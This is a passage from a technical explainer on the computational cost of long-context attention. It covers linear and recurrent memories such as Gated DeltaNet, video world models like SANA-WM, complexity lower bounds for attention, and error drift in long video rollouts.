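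Subquadratic also hired Appen to test whether SubQ could find information in long texts. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026), in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test*, hid one fact in a long text and asked the model to return it, 50 times at each length. The model found it every time at 1 and 2 million tokens and 98 percent of the time at 6 and 12 million. But the two longest tests used what they call a "nano variant" of the model, although Subquadratic attributes the results to SubQ 1.1 Small.

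A model that searches by content can easily find one unusual fact in unrelated text, because the fact stands out. Questions about the whole text are harder. On RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, SubQ 1.1 Small scored 99.12 percent at 128,000 tokens, and its errors were mostly on tasks such as finding the most common words. A model that attends to 16,000 tokens covers an eighth of a text that long, but only about a sixtieth of a million-token text.

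The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reported doubts about the claim in June 2026, when only a handful of people had access to the model. Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said the company may have built something useful, but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the quadratic bottleneck. The claim is hard to settle mainly because of the company's secrecy. A quadratic search that uses very little compute can look the same as a linear one up to a few million tokens.

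Subquadratic has since publicly released SubQ Savant, a model with a larger context window. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, 2 December 2026) reports a context window of 4 million tokens and a RULER score of 92.6 percent at that length. Savant starts its answer after 10.3 seconds with 1 million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with 4 million. Four times the input took 4.4 times as long, which is close to linear, whereas purely quadratic growth would have made it take 16 times as long. On agentic software engineering, Savant scored 66.4 percent, compared with 71.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 59.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

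Savant is also cheap. Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence* lists $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.01 per million cached ones. At those prices, input for the earlier example, an agent taking 200 steps of 5,000 tokens, would cost about $1.10, compared with $24.90 on Claude Opus 5.5. The price doesn't show what the computation costs Subquadratic, because a start-up may sell below cost to win customers.

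Sparse attention doesn't shrink the KV cache, because the model might attend to any old token at the next step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for a 4-million-token history would take 524 GB, more than six H100s can hold. To save that memory, a model has to discard part of the past for good, as windows and compression do, or merge it into a recurrent state of fixed size.

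## Can a fixed-size memory replace the growing history?

A recurrent state stores the whole past in a fixed-size memory. The simplest way to build such a memory into a transformer is linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

### Attention without the softmax

In ordinary softmax attention, the weight on each old token depends on e^(q·k), where q is the current query and k is the token's key. Because the exponential contains both q and k, the model can't compute the weighted sum over the old tokens' values until it has the query, so it has to keep every key and value until then.

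Without the exponential, the output is a sum of the old values v, each multiplied by its score:

o = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … + v_t(k_t · q)

The query now appears in every term as a plain factor, so it can move outside the sum:

o = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_tk_tᵀ) q = S_t q

Each term vkᵀ is a matrix that holds every number in the value times every number in the key. All these matrices have the same size, so their sum S has that size too, and each new token only adds to it:

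S_t = S_{t−1} + v_tk_tᵀ

If keys and values have d numbers each, writing a token to the memory and reading from it take about 4d² FLOPs in total, no matter how many tokens came before.

In the earlier example, "barked" had the query (2, 1), and the keys were (0, 0) for "The", (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "barked". Suppose the values are the single numbers 5, 10 and 20. The memory is then 5·(0, 0) + 10·(1, 0) + 20·(0, 1) = (10, 20), and multiplying it by the query gives 2·10 + 1·20 = 40. Dividing by the total score, 3, turns this into an average. The weights are 0, 0.67 and 0.33, compared with the softmax's 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. (The model gets the total score from a running sum of the keys. Real systems often also remove negative numbers from the queries and keys, so that scores can't cancel out.)

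The two methods differ much more when there are many tokens. Suppose one useful token scores 8 and a thousand others each score 1. Softmax gives the useful token 52 percent of the weight, while linear attention gives it 0.8 percent. The memory also doesn't record which tokens it came from. For example, two tokens with the key (1, 0) and values 4 and 6 would have left the same memory as "dog" did.

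The memory is small. Transformers split their keys and values among heads that compute attention separately. With 112 numbers in each key and value per head, S takes up as much space as the keys and values of 56 tokens, while one latent frame of Wan's 720p video has 3,600 tokens.

### Decay and overwriting

A plain sum gives old and new observations the same weight, even when the new one contradicts the old. Suppose a memory stores a door's colour as 5 under the key (1, 0) and a wall's colour as 3 under the key (0, 1). Someone then repaints the door, and its colour becomes 9. The table shows what the memory would return under three update rules.

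| Rule | New memory | Door | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | S + vkᵀ | 14 | 3 |
| Decay, with α = 0.5 | αS + vkᵀ | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Delta rule, with β = 1 | S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ | 9 | 3 |

Decay fades the door's old colour in memory, but it fades what is stored about the wall just as much. The delta rule looks up Sk, the value the memory returns for the key k, and writes only the difference between Sk and the new value. This corrects the door and leaves the wall unchanged, but the rule replaces one entry at a time, so it can't quickly clear the memory when the scene or subject changes.

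Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two rules into Gated DeltaNet:

S_t = α_tS_{t−1}(I − β_tk_tk_tᵀ) + β_tv_tk_tᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves the memory unchanged. The bracket removes a share β_t of what the memory stored under the key k_t, the last term writes the new value, and α_t scales down everything else. The network computes α_t and β_t from each token, so it learns in training when to overwrite one entry and when to clear the whole memory.

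In one test, small language models with 1.3 billion parameters had to find a number hidden in a long text. At about 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet found it 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Mamba-2, which forgets only through decay. At about 8,000 tokens, the scores fell to 30 and 17 percent. Gated DeltaNet's update rule helped, but both memories mostly failed at a length that an agent reaches within a few steps.

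### Mamba and test-time training

State-space models also update a fixed-size state by a linear rule at each step. Mamba, the best-known family, makes the rule's coefficients depend on the input. Apart from details, Mamba-2's update is the decay rule in the table, so it is a form of linear attention. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes StateSpaceDiffuser, which adds Mamba to a video world model with a short memory so that it can use a longer history, with computation that grows linearly with the history's length.

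Test-time training treats the memory as a small model that keeps learning while the large one runs. The memory matrix S should return v when given k, so its error is ½|Sk − v|². One step of gradient descent changes S to S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ, which is the delta rule. Other versions replace the matrix with a small neural network, which can store more complicated relationships but takes more computation per token.

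### SANA-WM, a one-minute world model

*SANA-WM* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model from NVIDIA that generates 60 seconds of 720p video from a first image, a text description and a camera path. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and 20 layers. Every fourth layer uses ordinary softmax attention, and the other 15 use Gated DeltaNet. The model compresses video into about an eighth as many tokens as Wan does, so a minute takes roughly 108,000 tokens.

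The memory updates once per latent frame, so about 900 tokens write to it together. Many of them have similar keys, which can make the delta rule overshoot. If 900 tokens with the same key each contributed a full replacement of the same entry, the factor in the bracket would be 1 − 900, and the old value would be multiplied by −899. Zhu and colleagues therefore shrink the keys in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so the total correction can never exceed 1. In tests, training broke down at the first step without any scaling, and at step 16 with the usual scaling for single tokens.

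SANA-WM needed 51 GB of memory to generate a 60-second video, while a version with softmax attention in every layer ran out of memory on an H100 before reaching 60 seconds. A server with eight H100s generated 24.1 one-minute clips an hour with SANA-WM, or 20 minutes of GPU time per clip. The same server generated 0.6 clips an hour with LingBot-World, a 28-billion-parameter model, or about 13 GPU-hours per clip, and the clips were only 480p.

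The fixed-size memory accounts for only part of this gap. SANA-WM also has less than a tenth as many parameters, and the stronger compression alone made each denoising step 3.4 times faster on five-second clips.

SANA-WM matched LingBot-World in revisit consistency after a second model, with 17 billion parameters, refined its clips. Zhu and colleagues measured this by comparing frames from different times when the camera was at nearly the same viewpoint. SANA-WM scored 14.5 dB on simple camera paths and 14.8 dB on hard ones, while LingBot-World scored 14.6 dB and 14.1 dB.

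A distilled version with four denoising steps and 4-bit numbers takes 34 seconds to denoise the minute of video on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Its softmax layers attend only to the first latent frame and a window of recent ones, which keeps memory use constant. Anything else from earlier in the video has to come from the recurrent state.

### How quickly the memory fades

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HLA-WM*, measured how much of an early scene remains in SANA-WM's memory. They divided the minute into 40 chunks of 1.5 seconds. Each chunk changes the memory in the same way:

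S_i = S_{i−1}A_i + B_i

Here B_i is what chunk i writes, and A_i is how it fades and overwrites the existing memory. Whatever chunk 3 writes passes through A₄ to A₃₅ before it can affect the memory after chunk 35.

In their example, the camera left a place at chunk 3 and returned after a long loop at chunk 35, about 48 seconds later. By then, the average size of the product of those matrices had fallen to 0.0416, so about 4 percent of the scene's influence remained. That is a loss of 9 to 10 percent per chunk, or about half the memory every ten seconds. The place looked substantially different when the camera returned.

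Most of the chunks in between showed other places and had little to do with the scene the camera returned to. The memory fades with time, but whether an old scene matters depends on where the camera is. The 0.0416 figure comes from a single trajectory and averages over the whole memory, so particular details may have survived better or worse.

### Recombining the summaries

HLA-WM stores the pair (A_i, B_i) for each chunk and rebuilds the memory from only the chunks that matter. This works because the pair depends on the chunk's own keys, values and gates, and not on what was in the memory beforehand. Applying chunk i and then chunk j gives

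(SA_i + B_i)A_j + B_j = S(A_iA_j) + (B_iA_j + B_j)

The result has the same form as a single chunk's update, so any sequence of chunks reduces to one pair. The system can skip a chunk by leaving out its pair, without running old video through the network again.

Suppose, using single numbers instead of matrices, that chunk 3 writes 10 to memory and each later chunk keeps 90 percent of what is there. After chunk 34, the 10 has shrunk to 0.38. If the system combines only chunks 3 and 34, the 10 shrinks to 9.

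For each new chunk, HLA-WM combines the first chunk, the most recent one (or the three most recent after a sharp turn) and the earlier chunk whose camera views overlap most with the new chunk's. It uses the same chunks for the softmax layers' KV cache. Chen and colleagues didn't retrain SANA-WM, so the model has to use combinations of memories that weren't in its training.

The table shows revisit consistency on SANA-WM's own test for the distilled four-step model on an H200 GPU. The first number in each pair is for simple camera paths and the second is for hard ones.

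| Version | SANA-WM, dB | With HLA-WM, dB | Frames per second, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 9.18 / 9.37 | 9.91 / 10.11 | 22.4 → 22.1 |
| Refined chunk by chunk | 14.44 / 14.12 | 14.82 / 14.47 | 8.28 → 8.21 |
| Refined as a whole clip | 13.04 / 13.05 | 13.56 / 13.51 | 7.70 → 7.70 |

Without refinement, HLA-WM gained 0.74 dB on average, a 16 percent reduction in squared error. It also cut rotation error, the angle between the intended camera direction and the one in the generated video, by 28.5 percent, from about 20 degrees to 14. It was at most 1.6 percent slower and stored 2.15 GiB of history for a minute of video, a twelfth of what a full KV cache would need.

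Revisit consistency is still low in absolute terms. At 10 dB, matching pixels typically differ by about a third of the full brightness range, and two images of random noise would score 7.8 dB. But even a perfect model would score imperfectly, because the test compares views from cameras that can be up to half a metre and 20 degrees apart. Chen and colleagues don't report what a real video would score.

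Refinement adds 3.5 to 5 dB but makes generation much slower. For video that plays at 16 frames per second, the unrefined version runs faster than real time and the refined ones at about half real-time speed. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the slower, many-step SANA-WM scored about 14 dB without refinement, so the fast version's low scores probably come more from distillation, or from other changes made for speed, than from Gated DeltaNet itself.

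Choosing chunks by camera position worked only slightly better than spacing them evenly through the video. In a test on the hard camera paths, where each method kept about six chunks, the two scored 10.00 dB and 9.91 dB. Keeping only the most recent six scored 9.29 dB, slightly worse than the original model. Even spacing may work less well on longer videos, because six chunks cover a smaller share of them.

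HLA-WM's memory grows by one summary with each chunk, so it isn't fixed in size. At 2.15 GiB per minute, an hour of video would need about 129 GiB.

### How much a fixed memory can hold

A fixed-size memory has the same problem as a summary of an agent's transcript, because different histories can produce the same memory. *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms* (Ye, 2026) calculates how large the memory must be to avoid this. Suppose a model reads a table of n entries, each with one of n possible values, then must answer a question about any one entry. There are nⁿ possible tables, and each needs its own memory state. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states, so b must be at least n log₂ n, which is about 20 million bits for a million entries. Ordinary attention can answer any such question because its KV cache grows with the table.

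This bound is far from the practical limit for SANA-WM. The states in its 15 recurrent layers hold about 60 million bits at 16 bits per number, in principle enough for a table of 2.8 million entries.

Interference between entries becomes a problem much sooner. In the repainting example, the wall's colour didn't change because its key was perpendicular to the door's. If the delta rule had instead stored the value 9 under the key (0.8, 0.6), it would have changed the door from 5 to 7.6 and the wall from 3 to 4.9. Yang and colleagues call these clashes "memory collisions". A head with 112 numbers per key has room for at most 112 mutually perpendicular keys, so SANA-WM's 300 recurrent heads have room for at most 33,600 in total, for a video of about 108,000 tokens.

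A model with a fixed-size memory doesn't need to store every token separately, because much of a video repeats itself. But if new scenes keep appearing, it eventually has to lose some detail of the old ones. Its developers choose which details it can lose, either directly or through the training data.

### Combining a fixed memory with exact attention

*Attend Locally, Remember Linearly* (Li, Shah and Shang, 2026) uses softmax attention inside each frame, where fine spatial detail matters, and a Gated DeltaNet memory across frames. Every token in a new frame reads the same memory, which updates only once the frame is finished, so partly denoised frames never enter it. Converting an existing frame-by-frame model, the 1.3-billion-parameter Causal Forcing, took 156 GPU-hours of training.

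The table shows the results for clips of 81 and 921 frames on one GPU. The score, out of 100, comes from VBench, a set of automatic quality tests.

| Layers converted | 81 frames: time, memory, score | 921 frames: time, memory, score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 s, 23.3 GB, 83.2 | 358 s, 87.9 GB, 75.7 |
| Half | 8.7 s, 20.5 GB, 84.5 | 227 s, 57.0 GB, 78.3 |
| Three quarters | 8.7 s, 19.1 GB, 82.0 | 158 s, 40.5 GB, 71.6 |

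Converting three quarters of the layers made generating the longer clip 2.26 times faster and cut memory use by 54 percent, but the score fell by four points. Converting half of them gave a smaller speedup, and the score rose above the original model's. That is surprising for a model with a lossy memory. One possible reason is that the original's quality falls as its history grows, as happened with full attention in DecMem's experiments. The unconverted layers still have a growing KV cache, so total computation rises with the square of the length, though more slowly than before. VBench doesn't test whether a place looks the same on a second visit.

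A fixed-size memory can also hold a limited number of actual tokens. *Linear Scaling Video VLMs for Long Video Understanding* (Eyzaguirre, Wu and Niebles, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about existing videos. Normally, each frame the model reads attends to all earlier frames. With the paper's method, StateKV, each frame attends only to itself and 4,096 tokens carried over from the past. After each frame, the system keeps the tokens that received the most attention and drops the rest, so the compute for reading grows linearly with the video's length.

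On VideoMME, a benchmark of questions about videos, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 62.5 percent correctly with StateKV and 64.2 percent with full attention. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family, using full attention and about as much arithmetic as the larger model with StateKV, scored 46.2 percent. Eyzaguirre and colleagues conclude that using the saved compute to run a larger model more than makes up for the accuracy lost to the approximation. Across seven models, StateKV stayed much closer to full attention than a sliding window that used the same compute. The loss was sometimes larger, and on a different benchmark one model fell from 75.8 to 71.4 percent.

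The comparison includes only the arithmetic for reading the video. StateKV also keeps the full KV cache, because the model attends to all of it when writing the answer. Memory use therefore still grows with the length of the video, and a larger model stores more for each token. StateKV runs faster than full attention only when the video is long enough. The tests covered at most 512 frames at one frame per second, about eight and a half minutes.

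### Language models

Several language models also mix linear and full attention, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Hunyuan-TurboS (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026, *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*). Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear have three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, the same ratio as SANA-WM.

With that ratio, the KV cache is about a quarter of the size. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 8B, a million-token transcript would need about 33 GB instead of 131 GB. Loading the cache often limits the speed of agents, so the smaller cache may matter more than the saved arithmetic. But at 4 million tokens, the cache would be back to 131 GB, and the work in the full-attention layers would still grow with the square of the length.

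A recurrent state also makes prompt caching less flexible. A provider can cut a KV cache at any token and reuse everything before the cut. A recurrent state mixes all the tokens it has processed, so the provider can resume only from points where it saved a copy. This causes few problems for an agent that only adds to the end of its transcript.

At least one developer has gone back to full attention. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model, released in June 2025, but full attention throughout M2, released that October. Its team said that their hybrid models had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale were clearly weaker at reasoning that chains several facts together. They also said the software for running linear attention was much less mature. The same month, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi Linear, reported that its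 hybrid did better than full attention in its comparisons. The two companies tested different models on different tasks, so the results don't show whether the weakness is in linear attention generally or only in MiniMax's version.

Ye and colleagues proved a result that seems to fit MiniMax's experience. They considered a chain of L lookups in which each answer determines the next lookup, and the model has to finish without writing out intermediate steps. A network with L + 1 full-attention layers can do this, but a hybrid with only L − 1 can't, even with 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers after each one (4,096 when L = 2).

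The proof applies only to inputs that are extremely long relative to the model's size. For a chain of two lookups and a model with 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, the input would need to be at least 2^16,384 tokens long, a number with nearly 5,000 digits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain what MiniMax saw. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say its real-world implications need testing.

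## Is quadratic cost unavoidable in principle?

The designs so far save computation by attending to less of the past or by replacing softmax attention. Another way would be an algorithm that computes softmax attention, exactly or nearly so, without comparing every query with every key. Similar savings are possible in sorting, where good methods need far fewer comparisons than there are pairs of items. For attention, theorists have evidence that no algorithm can do much better than quadratic time in general. In October 2026, though, a hypothesis that had long supported this view turned out to be false.

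### Conditional lower bounds

Nobody can yet prove unconditionally that attention takes quadratic time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes such proofs for general computers as far beyond current techniques. Theorists instead prove conditional lower bounds by showing how to turn any fast algorithm for attention into a fast algorithm for another problem, one for which decades of effort have not produced a fast algorithm. If none exists for that problem, none exists for attention either.

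For attention, the other problem is Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of n vectors made of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether you can pick a vector from each list so that the two never have a 1 in the same position. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are such a pair, but (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) aren't, because both start with a 1. Checking every pair takes n² comparisons, or a trillion for two lists of a million. According to the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, no algorithm does much better. More precisely, the hypothesis is that for any exponent below 2, such as 1.99, there is a number c such that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps when the vectors have c · log n entries.

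Attention can solve this problem. The construction in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is easiest to follow with two lists of vectors. The queries are the vectors in the first list, each multiplied by −20. The keys are the vectors in the second list, each with the value 1, plus one extra token with an all-zero key and the value 2.

The extra token always scores 0. A key that shares a 1 with the query scores −20 or lower, and even a million such keys have little combined weight, since 1,000,000 × e^−20 is about 0.002. If the query has no orthogonal partner, the extra token gets nearly all the weight and the output is about 2. If the query has an orthogonal partner, the partner's key also scores 0, and the output is at most 1.5.

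Even with an error of 0.2, an attention algorithm could tell these cases apart. If it took n^1.9 steps, it would solve Orthogonal Vectors in about the same number of steps, which would refute the hypothesis. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved a bound of this kind in 2023 for vectors whose length grows faster than log n, according to Huang and Chen (2026), *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*.

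### The refutation of SETH

Until October 2026, the main reason to believe the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns a problem called k-SAT. A k-SAT formula consists of clauses, each listing k variables or their negations. The task is to set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true entry. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and SETH was the hypothesis that, for long enough clauses, no algorithm is much faster than trying them all.

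Ryan Williams reduced k-SAT to Orthogonal Vectors. His reduction splits the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings, and gives each setting a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-settings together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. Each half gives N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so an algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, and SETH would be false.

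SETH turned out to be false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the exponent grows more slowly than n.

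The refutation of SETH didn't overturn the bounds on attention because Williams's conversion works in only one direction. It turns a formula into lists of vectors, but an arbitrary list of a million vectors doesn't come from a short formula, so there is no formula to give the new algorithm. Huang and Chen derive the quadratic bound directly from the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. Chukhin wrote in November 2026 that this hypothesis was still open, even for two lists, and that nobody knew how to get a much faster algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors from the new results. No refutation of the hypothesis appears to have been published by early December.

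The hypothesis is less secure than before, though, because two others of the same kind were refuted in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Theorists had believed it required n² steps, but Bill Gasarch reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a new algorithm takes about n^1.9992.

Some support for the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors remains. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open. Williams's conversion works for clauses of any length, so this version implies that Orthogonal Vectors is hard when the vectors can be long. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from a different hypothesis, about formulas whose clauses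 get longer as the number of variables grows. But that hypothesis has had much less scrutiny than SETH.

Chukhin also proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits with a fixed number of layers need nearly n² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors. This is only modest evidence that quadratic cost is unavoidable, because such circuits are weak. They need an enormous number of gates even to check whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, which an ordinary program can do in one pass.

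### When attention is easier

Attention takes much less computation when the scores are small. Alman and Song (2023) studied queries and keys with about log n entries each. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result: attention takes nearly linear time if every entry stays well below √log n in magnitude, and nearly quadratic time, assuming SETH, once entries reach about √log n. *Pin down the exact entry-size threshold for fast attention*, an August 2026 page on the open problem, traces the hardness proof back to Orthogonal Vectors, so the quadratic bound doesn't depend on SETH alone.

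Alman and Song divide each score by the number of entries in each vector, so entries of √log n give scores of up to log n. The threshold is there because a token needs a score of about ln n to stand out. For example, a token needs a score of 13.8 to get half the weight when a million other tokens score 0. If all scores are far smaller than ln n, attention is close to a plain average of the values.

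The fast algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial. The simplest, 1 + x, lets the query move outside the sum, as in linear attention. But a polynomial approximates the exponential well only for scores up to about its degree, so scores of 14 need a degree of about 14. With 112 numbers per key, as in SANA-WM, the resulting memory would hold about 10¹⁸ numbers. The method is therefore fast mainly when scores are too small for attention to focus on one item, so it doesn't help an agent find one file name in a long transcript.

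Attention also takes less computation when queries and keys have only a few numbers each. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm ignores keys that score far below the best one. With a million tokens, all the keys that score more than 20.7 below the best have a combined weight of at most about 0.001. If each key is a single number, the keys that matter for a query are the largest ones (or the smallest, if the query is negative). The algorithm sorts the keys once, stores running totals, and looks up the right total for each query.

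With two numbers per key, the keys are points on a plane, and the ones that matter lie on one side of a line whose direction depends on the query. A geometric index can add up the points on that side without visiting each one, but it helps less as keys get longer. For d numbers per key, the computation takes about n^(2 − 1/d) steps. In November 2026, Huang and Chen found a method that lowers the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down.

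The table applies both formulas to a million tokens, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers per key | Speedup over comparing all pairs, Gupta and colleagues | Speedup, Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 250 |
| 112 | 1.13 | 1.6 |

In a model with 112 numbers per key, the omitted factors would cancel the gain. If Huang and Chen's method had just one extra factor of log₂ n, it would be faster than comparing all pairs only for texts longer than about 10⁶⁷ tokens. Gupta and colleagues' method can also handle long keys if the query or key matrix has low rank, so that a few numbers are enough to describe each of its rows.

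The lower bounds apply as soon as the number of entries grows with n, however slowly. Because 112 is a fixed number, a real model strictly falls in the easy case. In practice, it behaves as if it were in the hard case, because 112 is large compared with log₂ of a million, which is about 20.

### Whole transformers

A transformer runs many attention heads in each of its many layers, so an algorithm might save work by computing them together. Some other problems allow this. For example, multiplying a matrix by n different vectors takes less work in one batch than one vector at a time.

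Saha and colleagues show that, in the worst case, computing all of a transformer's attention heads together cannot be much faster than computing them one at a time. For L layers with H heads each, and N tokens, the standard method takes about LHN² steps. Earlier bounds ruled out only algorithms faster than roughly LHN + N², because each head has to read its input and at least one head takes quadratic time. They raised the bound to nearly LHN² by encoding a three-list version of Orthogonal Vectors in a transformer. The first two lists are in the input text, and the weights of each head hold one vector from the third list, so computing the whole transformer checks every combination. The bound assumes that the three-list problem takes about n³ steps for lists of n vectors. SETH implies this hypothesis, which is part of the conjecture that Chukhin describes as open.

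For transformers whose token vectors contain as many numbers as the text has tokens, they proved a bound of LHN^ω without such a hypothesis. Here ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, meaning that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Their proof required ω to be greater than 2, which nobody had shown at the time. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 2.25, a result Gasarch discusses in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Such a transformer therefore needs about LHN^2.25 operations. The bound covers only algorithms built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, and it doesn't apply to long videos, which have far more tokens than a model has numbers per token.

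### What the bounds don't cover

All these bounds concern the worst case. The proofs use inputs, and in Saha and colleagues' case also weights, constructed to make attention as hard as possible to compute. Such inputs may never arise when a trained model processes real text. The approximate methods KDEformer and HyperAttention run in subquadratic time when the data has favourable properties.

The bounds also apply only to algorithms that reproduce the output of softmax attention. A model with linear or sparse attention computes something else, and its text or video may still be as good. Saha and colleagues cite a proof that no subquadratic alternative can capture every relationship between pairs of tokens, even approximately. But DecMem's advantage over full attention on long videos suggests that a good model may not need every relationship.

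The bounds do limit what an index can guarantee. If the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds, no index for a sparse-attention model with long keys can find the best match for every query, on every input, in n^1.9 steps. Fast indexes such as Millidge's tree of summaries must therefore miss the best match on some inputs. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens on real transcripts.

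Refuting the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis might not reduce the computation needed to generate long videos, because the new algorithm might be faster only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever use. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM algorithm's n^1.9992 is only 1.1 percent smaller than n², and its constant factor could easily outweigh that saving. The algorithm that refuted SETH has a similar problem. For a formula with a million variables, its exponent is about 0.97n if the hidden constant is 1, only slightly below the exponent of n for trying every setting.

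A quadratic method can also use much less compute than full attention, as DeepSeek's sparse attention does. The lower bounds allow this because they set a minimum rate at which compute must grow with sequence length, but not a minimum amount of compute per comparison.

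## Does cost end long rollouts, or do errors end them first?

In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could support a few minutes of continuous interaction. The public version, released in January 2026, stopped after 60 seconds. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) lists this limit among the prototype's known shortcomings, along with imperfect physics and slow controls, but doesn't explain it.

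One possible reason for such short sessions is cost, since every session occupies expensive hardware and the model has to store a growing history. If so, cheaper chips would lengthen sessions. Another possible reason is drift, in which case more compute would only prolong a video that is already going wrong.

### How drift builds up

Yang and colleagues trained DecMem with teacher forcing, so every history in its training was real video. In use, a model trained this way has to continue from chunks it generated itself. If the first chunk comes out slightly too dark, the model treats the darkness as part of the scene, because no training history had that flaw, and it may make the next chunk darker still.

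A simple formula shows how this can develop. Suppose each chunk adds a new error of size 1, and the model carries over a times the error that was already there:

e_n = a · e_{n−1} + 1

If a is below 1, the model corrects part of each mistake and the error levels off at 1/(1 − a). If a is above 1, the model amplifies its mistakes. The table uses chunks of 1.5 seconds.

| a | Error after one minute (40 chunks) | Error after one hour (2,400 chunks) |
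|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 1.05 | 121 | about 10⁵² |

In the last row, the picture would collapse long before the end of the hour. Real drift is more complicated than a single number, but a model with a = 0.9 could run for an hour with hardly more error than it had after a minute. With a = 1.05, the picture would collapse however much hardware was added.

The value of a also depends on the kind of error. A video model has learned what real footage looks like, which can pull an overly dark picture back towards normal. But if a red door shifts slightly towards orange, the door still looks realistic, and nothing corrects it unless the model can attend to the original frames. For errors like this, a is close to 1. If they go in random directions, they partly cancel, so the typical change grows with the square root of the number of chunks, to about 6 after a minute and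 49 after an hour. A video can therefore look realistic throughout while the street in it slowly turns into a different street.

### Training on the model's own output

*MBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory in video world models, mentions two kinds of training that reduce drift. One adds noise to the real history so that the model learns to handle imperfect frames. The other trains the model on history it generated itself, as in *Self Forcing*. If the first chunk of a training clip comes out too dark, the model must continue from it, and training favours continuations that return to normal brightness. This lowers a in the formula.

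Zhang and colleagues treat these methods as separate from memory design. The methods make a model more robust to a flawed history, but don't lengthen the history it can use.

To correct errors that appear after a minute, the training program has to generate one-minute rollouts. The *Self Forcing* version of the small Wan generates 17 frames per second on an H100, so a one-minute clip takes 57 seconds. Generating 640,000 such clips (say, 10,000 training steps with 64 clips each) would take about 10,000 GPU-hours and cost about $30,000 at $3 an hour, which a large company can easily afford.

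Training on the clips is harder than generating them. The Wan developers estimate that one training pass of their larger model over a minute of 720p video would produce about 7 terabytes of intermediate results, enough to fill the memory of 87 H100s. Recomputing some of these results instead of storing them saves memory but takes longer.

Another problem is the teacher network, which evaluates the student's clips in distribution matching. A teacher such as Wan, which was trained on five-second clips, can't reliably evaluate a minute of video. Developers can instead have it evaluate five-second excerpts from a long rollout, which trains the student to make the fiftieth second look realistic. But no excerpt contains both the fifth second and the fiftieth, so the training never penalises a door for changing colour between them.

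Hour-long generation is less impressive than it sounds. A model that uses a fixed window of recent frames needs only 60 times as much compute for an hour as for a minute. If it also corrects its visual errors, the last minute can look as good as the first. Runway Characters suits this because its cache never grows. An hour-long video from such a model would be good evidence that its pictures don't degrade, but it wouldn't show that the model remembers anything from minute 5 at minute 50.

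Keeping the full KV cache for the whole hour would take far more hardware. By the earlier calculation, the small Wan's cache takes 160 GB for a minute of 720p video, so an hour would need 9.6 TB for a single user, which is the memory of 120 H100s.

### Genie's session lengths

| Model | Session length | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 (2024) | Up to 60 seconds | Often broke down much earlier |
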